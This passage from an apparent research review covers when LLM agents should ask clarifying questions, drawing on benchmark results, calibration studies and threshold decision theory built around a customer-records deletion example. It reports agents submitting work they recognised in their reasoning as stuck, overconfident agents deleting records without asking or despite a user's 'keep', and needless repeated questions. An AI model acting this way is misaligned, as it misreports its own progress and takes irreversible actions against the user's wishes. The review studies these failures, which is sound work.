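On the software-tool tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points. By the benchmark's figures, Claude needed about 6 questions for each additional task solved and GPT-5.2 about 14. At 2 minutes a question, that is 12 minutes of the user's time for Claude and 28 for GPT-5.2. On code repair, Claude seldom asked and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 went from 10 points behind Claude to 12 points ahead, using about 13 questions per additional task. Those questions would take about 26 minutes of a user's time. A repaired program is probably worth that, so Claude probably asked too little.

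The agents correctly asked more when the stakes were higher and the user was more available. They averaged 0.99 questions per attempt when the gap was critical and the user was waiting to help, and 0.22 when it was harmless and the user was busy.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to spot. Each of their 300 tasks has three to five obstacles, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". Most become apparent only after the agent has started work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the obstacles when it could look at the database, but 11% when it had to ask its questions without looking.

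In the next table, recall is the share of obstacles that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were about an obstacle.

| Tasks | Model | Success with full information | Success when it must ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Databases | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Databases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
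| Programming | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Programming | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The agents' judgement is better than the fall in success suggests, because an agent has to resolve every obstacle to pass. An agent that independently spots each of four obstacles 60% of the time will spot all four in only 13% of attempts. Still, recall of 23 to 61% is low for information the agents needed to pass.

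### Three ways to go wrong

Trinh and colleagues had an LLM classify more than 3,600 failures, and the main kinds call for different remedies.

Agents often don't notice that information is missing. On database tasks, 76 to 88% of the GPT models' reasoning failures came from confidently applying a mistaken belief, and being able to ask a person hardly changed this. Vague wording may make missing information harder to notice. In *LHAW*, agents often confidently assumed the wrong thing when a request mentioned only "the file", but deleting the detail entirely sometimes made the gap obvious. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested agents that operate phones and found that they phrased their questions well but frequently failed to recognise when they needed to ask.

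An agent may also notice the gap and still not ask. In 45% of the failures that the LLM classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway. Better estimates of p would not help, because the agent already has doubts but doesn't act on them. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, agents that stopped without acting almost never refused outright. They either asked a question or left the task undone without asking.

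The remaining failure is asking about something that doesn't matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro found nearly as many obstacles in the database tasks as Claude, but almost two-thirds of its questions were not about any of them. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all models asked fewer questions than its programming tasks required, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than most but often missed the key ambiguity.

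Agents also ask when the user has nothing to add. Luo and colleagues tested ten models on 6,120 simulated conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again 63% of the time after a precise answer, when it should have gone ahead. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again about 85% of the time after a user refused to clarify. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the opposite fault and went ahead after 63% of vague replies.

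Luo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models generally answer too early, and increasingly so as a conversation continues. They base the claim about longer conversations on scores that fall sharply after the first turn. But for all ten models, the second-turn score almost exactly equals the first-turn score multiplied by the model's accuracy on the second turn alone. A model apparently counts as right on the second turn only if it was also right on the first, so its score would fall even if its judgement stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly about 75% of the time on each turn.

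Newer models have the same problems. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total, and only 24% of these concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

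On the same tasks, four models scored higher in attempts where they asked a question than in attempts where they didn't, and five scored lower. The lower scores were partly due to the simulated users, since 9% of their answers contradicted the task. The average score was 0.14 in those cases and 0.29 in the others.

Training can improve both recall and precision. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about an obstacle and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Under these figures alone, asking raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than a one-in-four chance of being relevant, and a final bonus for the share of obstacles found lowers that cutoff further. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice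 versa, which suggests that it learned a general ability to recognise gaps it could not fill on its own.

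## What if the agent's probabilities or stakes are wrong?

The threshold formulas take p, B and H as given, but an LLM agent has to estimate all three. Suppose an agent reports a 0.98 probability that the user wants the customer records deleted, but is right in only 90% of the cases where it reports 0.98. Because 0.98 is above the upper asking threshold of 0.97, the agent deletes the records without asking, just as a doctor who overestimates the chance of influenza skips a worthwhile test. At the true probability of 0.90, deleting gains nothing on average, while asking gains an average of 6.1 minutes.

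Underconfidence does much less damage than overconfidence. An agent that reports 90% confidence when it is right 98% of the time asks a needless question and loses 0.8 minutes on average.

Overconfidence can also make the user's answer useless. Suppose company policy requires an agent to ask even though it reports a 0.995 probability that the records should be deleted. If the user answers "keep", Bayes' rule lowers that probability only to 0.91. This is still above the action threshold, so an agent that acts on its own estimate deletes the records anyway. If the true probability was 0.90 before the answer, it is 0.32 afterwards, and deletion loses 58 minutes on average.

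Errors in the stakes are similarly lopsided. At p = 0.8, an agent that wrongly believes there is a backup, and so sets H at 10 minutes instead of 90, deletes the records, which is 14.7 minutes worse than asking. An agent that sets H at 990 minutes leaves the records alone and misses the 4.7 minutes it would have gained by asking.

### How accurate are stated probabilities?

Agents can be badly overconfident about their own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents how likely they were to complete a task. Some predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Success depends on skill as well as on understanding the request, so the error in p may be smaller, but overconfidence is the harmful kind of error because it can lead an agent to act when it should ask.

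A stated probability may also measure a model's commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered questions and stated their confidence. In a separate step, each model chose whether to give its answer to a user or say "I don't know". A randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 51 to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stated confidence generally predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, and the pattern also appeared in four reasoning models. A report of 0.98 may therefore partly reflect the model's readiness to delete the records, and that readiness is a poor basis for deciding whether to delete them.

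Developers can correct stated probabilities if they have past cases with known outcomes. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate. Ding and colleagues reduced this error from 0.618 to 0.029 on factual questions by fitting a curve that maps stated confidence to actual accuracy. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) instead trained an agent on the outcomes of whole tasks in a simulated environment, which cut the error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but had more difficulty distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

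Even an average error of 0.029 is about as large as the gap between the upper asking threshold and certainty, so it could still decide whether the agent asks. Calibrated probabilities can also be uninformative. Suppose half of all requests have a p of 0.99 and half have a p of 0.61. An agent that reports 0.80 every time is perfectly calibrated, but it always asks and gains 4.7 minutes on average. An agent that can tell the two kinds of request apart gains 5.5 minutes on average.

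It is harder to check whether an agent judged a user's intent correctly than whether it answered a factual question correctly. Counting every logged deletion without a complaint as correct makes the agent look more accurate than it is, because some users won't have noticed the loss.

### Do models act on their own probabilities?

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model should then answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is the action threshold with B = 1 and H = λ. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points, the models hardly changed how often they declined. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

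The researchers then applied the cutoff in code, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the average score of all ten models when penalties were high. GPT-5-mini's penalty-adjusted score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every model still scored below the zero it would have got by never answering. Using a program to make an agent follow the right threshold therefore doesn't compensate for a p that is far too high.

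Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, report better results with some newer models. They asked nine models for probabilities and decisions on 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For the strongest models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted most responses well, and one stated probability provided over 90% of that predictive power. They also expressed each cutoff in three equivalent ways, as a probability, a bet and a statement of how much worse one error is than the other. Of three models they compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra stayed closest to the cutoffs, while weaker models changed their decisions when the wording changed.

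The two studies differ in their cutoffs as well as their models. Smolin and Wilder tested cutoffs between 0.05 and 0.33, far below the 0.90 needed to delete the records, whereas the models in the other study failed mainly at cutoffs above 0.90. Acting consistently on a probability also doesn't show that the probability is right. An agent that always follows its own p will still delete the records if it mistakenly sets p at 0.98.

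Ding and colleagues put corrected probabilities in the prompt, which had greatly improved play in their simple game. In more realistic tasks, the average reward rose only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293 when the model could look up facts and from 0.229 to 0.240 when it could test code. A version trained on the coding task with the probabilities adapted to the cost of tests, while a version trained without them always ran a test before its first attempt, regardless of cost. The experiments needed labelled examples to estimate the probabilities, and they used one small model, which consulted documents and tests rather than people.

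### Underestimating what is missing

An agent can notice that a request is incomplete but misjudge how much is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used problems with up to four missing facts that a model needs to determine the answer. On logic problems, models said that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of cases, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When models could choose how many facts to ask for, none picked exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time. Telling them the right number helped only modestly.

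Trinh and colleagues found that agents often overlook missing information, but their agents had to discover it while working. Huang and colleagues asked models directly how many facts were missing, which probably made the models look for missing facts.

In the earlier example with two unclear phrases, deletion is right only if "get rid of" means delete and "old" means a year without an order, each with a probability of 0.8. An agent that notices only the first unclear phrase asks about it and, after a "yes", is certain that deletion is right. The true probability is still 0.8, so deleting at that point loses 10 minutes on average. Counting the time for the question and the cases where the user says "no", the agent's average loss per request is also 10 minutes. Asking both questions gains 2.8 minutes on average, and leaving the records alone loses nothing.

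Models can recover from a poor first question by asking another. When the first question missed a needed fact but the second found one, most models got enough information almost as often as when the first question was right. The study treated every question as equally burdensome and did not include missing rules or unknown constraints.

### Intents that are on nobody's list

Suppose the user wants the agent to copy the customer records to a new sales system before removing the old ones. An agent that considers only deletion and archiving gives this intent a probability of 0, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, list this among the difficulties of Bayesian methods, which need a starting set of possibilities that includes the truth or something close to it.

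One remedy is to reserve some probability, q, for "something else". If immediate deletion would be wrong under every such intent, p cannot exceed 1 − q. With the original stakes, the agent will then ask before every deletion, however clear the request, if q is more than 3%. That threshold rises to 25% if a wrong deletion is easy to undo and falls to 0.3% if it is irreversible.

A developer who picks 5% because it sounds cautious in effect tells the agent to always ask about these records. Past requests give a better estimate, but only if there are many of them. If none of 100 past users wanted something unlisted, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate of 0.3% would take about 1,000 such requests.

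A reserve also doesn't determine which question the agent should ask. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for deletion, 0.1 for the archive and 0.2 for copying first, and that deleting or copying the records saves 10 minutes when that is what the user wants. Suppose also that users answer correctly, and that those who want the records copied first answer "keep" if given only two options.

| Question | Average time | Net value |
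|---|---|---|
| Delete or keep? | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| What should happen to the records? | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Delete, keep or something else? (with a 2-minute follow-up if needed) | 2.4 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

If half of the users who want copying answer "delete" to the two-way question, because they want the old records gone, asking that question loses 4 minutes on average. Adding "something else" as a third answer avoids the problem and takes less time than asking an open question.

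But the formula gives the better questions higher scores only if the agent expects to gain something by carrying out an unlisted intent. If the agent values "something else" at 0, as it might when it has no action in mind, the two-way question scores highest. The developer therefore has to supply both a value and a probability for intents that nobody has described.

### How large an error changes the decision?

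Sensitivity analysis varies an estimate to see when the recommended choice changes. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* applies it to a model that estimates the probability of pneumonia in patients on ventilators. Doctors should test when the probability is between 0.12 and 0.64, so a patient whose probability was 0.134 should be tested. The model assumed that 70% of patients with pneumonia have a raised white-cell count. If the true figure were below 67.6%, this patient's probability would fall below 0.12 and the doctor should not test.

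The table does the same for the records at p = 0.8, changing one value at a time.

| Quantity | Estimate | Range in which asking is still best |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.80 | 0.46 to 0.97 |
| Benefit B | 10 minutes | 3.8 to 378 minutes |
| Harm H | 90 minutes | 12.6 to 560 minutes |
| Accuracy of the answer | 95% | 77% or more |
| Cost of asking c | 2 minutes | Up to 6.7 minutes |

At p = 0.8, the agent can get any one of these values badly wrong and still be right to ask. At p = 0.96, if H is below 65 minutes, it should delete the records without asking, so an error of less than a third in H could change the decision.

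Checking the range for each value separately can miss the combined effect of several errors. If B is really 5 minutes and c is really 4, each is within its range, but asking loses 1.1 minutes on average. According to the pneumonia study, in models that follow a patient over time, the probability can also cross a threshold more than once as an input changes. Checking only the highest and lowest plausible values could miss a crossing in between.

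### Choosing when p is only a range

If the agent knows only that p lies within some range, it can choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice for an agent that knew p. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* shows that, for a choice between treating and not treating, this method compares the middle of the range with the treatment threshold. If p is between 0.75 and 0.99, the midpoint is 0.87, so an agent that cannot ask should leave the records alone.

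We can extend the method to asking by calculating the maximum regret of all three options.

| Range of p | Harm H | Delete | Leave | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.99 | 90 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 0 to 1 | 90 minutes | 90 minutes | 10 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| 0 to 1 | 990 minutes | 990 minutes | 10 minutes | 51.5 minutes |

With the original stakes, asking has the smallest maximum regret even if the agent knows nothing about p. If the deletion is irreversible, leaving the records alone is safer, because a mistaken "delete" does so much harm. The method requires B, H, the accuracy of the answer and a range that contains the true p, but not its exact value. It also doesn't account for which parts of the range are more likely, so an agent that uses an unnecessarily wide range will ask too often.

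### Asking for help without a trusted prior

Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that starts without probabilities for the possible outcomes. At each step it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. It aims to avoid any irreparable mistake, and it never learns how risky its own actions were.

They assume that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as good as the mentor's own choice in a similar one. Even so, they first show that in the worst case, an agent that asks in an ever smaller share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. They prove this by dividing the possible situations into more groups than the agent can ask about. The agent can't learn about one group from what the mentor does in another, so it must guess in most groups. The assumption about similar situations keeps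 the risk of each wrong guess small, but these risks add up.

If the mentor's behaviour also belongs to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps where it asks can both approach zero as the number of steps grows. To achieve this, the agent follows rules that have matched the mentor so far. It asks occasionally at random, and also when its situation is too unlike any in which the mentor took the action it is considering.

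*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do useful work where some actions have permanent effects. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often.

This approach could catch some intents the agent hasn't listed, because an unfamiliar request triggers a question even if the agent has no other reading of it. But it needs a good measure of similarity. "Get rid of the old customer records" is worded much like "get rid of the old log files", but the consequences are different. The guarantee also covers only how the agent compares with its mentor, so it doesn't protect a user who gives a wrong answer.

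The agent's questions may become rarer very slowly. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the 2024 bound allows questions in about 10% of a million steps if one number describes each situation, and in 72% if ten numbers do. An agent may ask fewer questions than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Does a simple rule avoid the problem?

A threshold of 0.97 looks precise even if the agent has guessed every number behind it. A rule such as "ask before every deletion" needs no estimates, and an overconfident p cannot override it. For the customer records, if p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, always asking loses only about 4 seconds per request compared with perfect use of the thresholds. Suppose instead that the agent reports 0.98 for a group of requests, but the true probability is 0.90 for some of them and 0.98 for the rest. Always asking is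 then better than trusting the report if more than about one in nine are at 0.90.

The rule works well because of the stakes, even though they aren't part of it. With the same spread of probabilities, always asking loses 38 seconds per request if a wrong deletion is easy to undo. If the deletion is irreversible, an agent that always asks the quick question and follows the answer loses 8.2 minutes per request. A fixed confidence cutoff also depends on unstated numbers. The paper on regret proves that, when the probabilities are right, the maximum loss from a wrong cutoff is proportional to its distance from the correct one. For an agent that cannot ask, a cutoff of 0.80 can lose up to 10 minutes with the original stakes and up to 190 minutes if the deletion is irreversible.

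One advantage of simple rules is that a developer can adjust the cutoff to compensate for wrong probabilities. The same paper shows that when the prediction model is wrong, the formula's threshold may not be the best one. If an agent is right only 90% of the time when it reports a probability of 0.98, a developer can raise the cutoff above 0.98 without correcting the probabilities. Tuning the cutoff on past results makes this adjustment automatically, but the developer has to repeat it when the model or the mix of tasks changes.

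It is therefore better to deal with false precision by replacing single estimates with ranges than by leaving the estimates out. If asking is best throughout the plausible ranges, a simple rule to ask gives the same result with less work. If the ranges cross a threshold, the developer needs to find out more, such as whether the company keeps a backup. If there is a backup, the developer can correct a written estimate of H, whereas a cutoff without estimates doesn't show that the backup matters.
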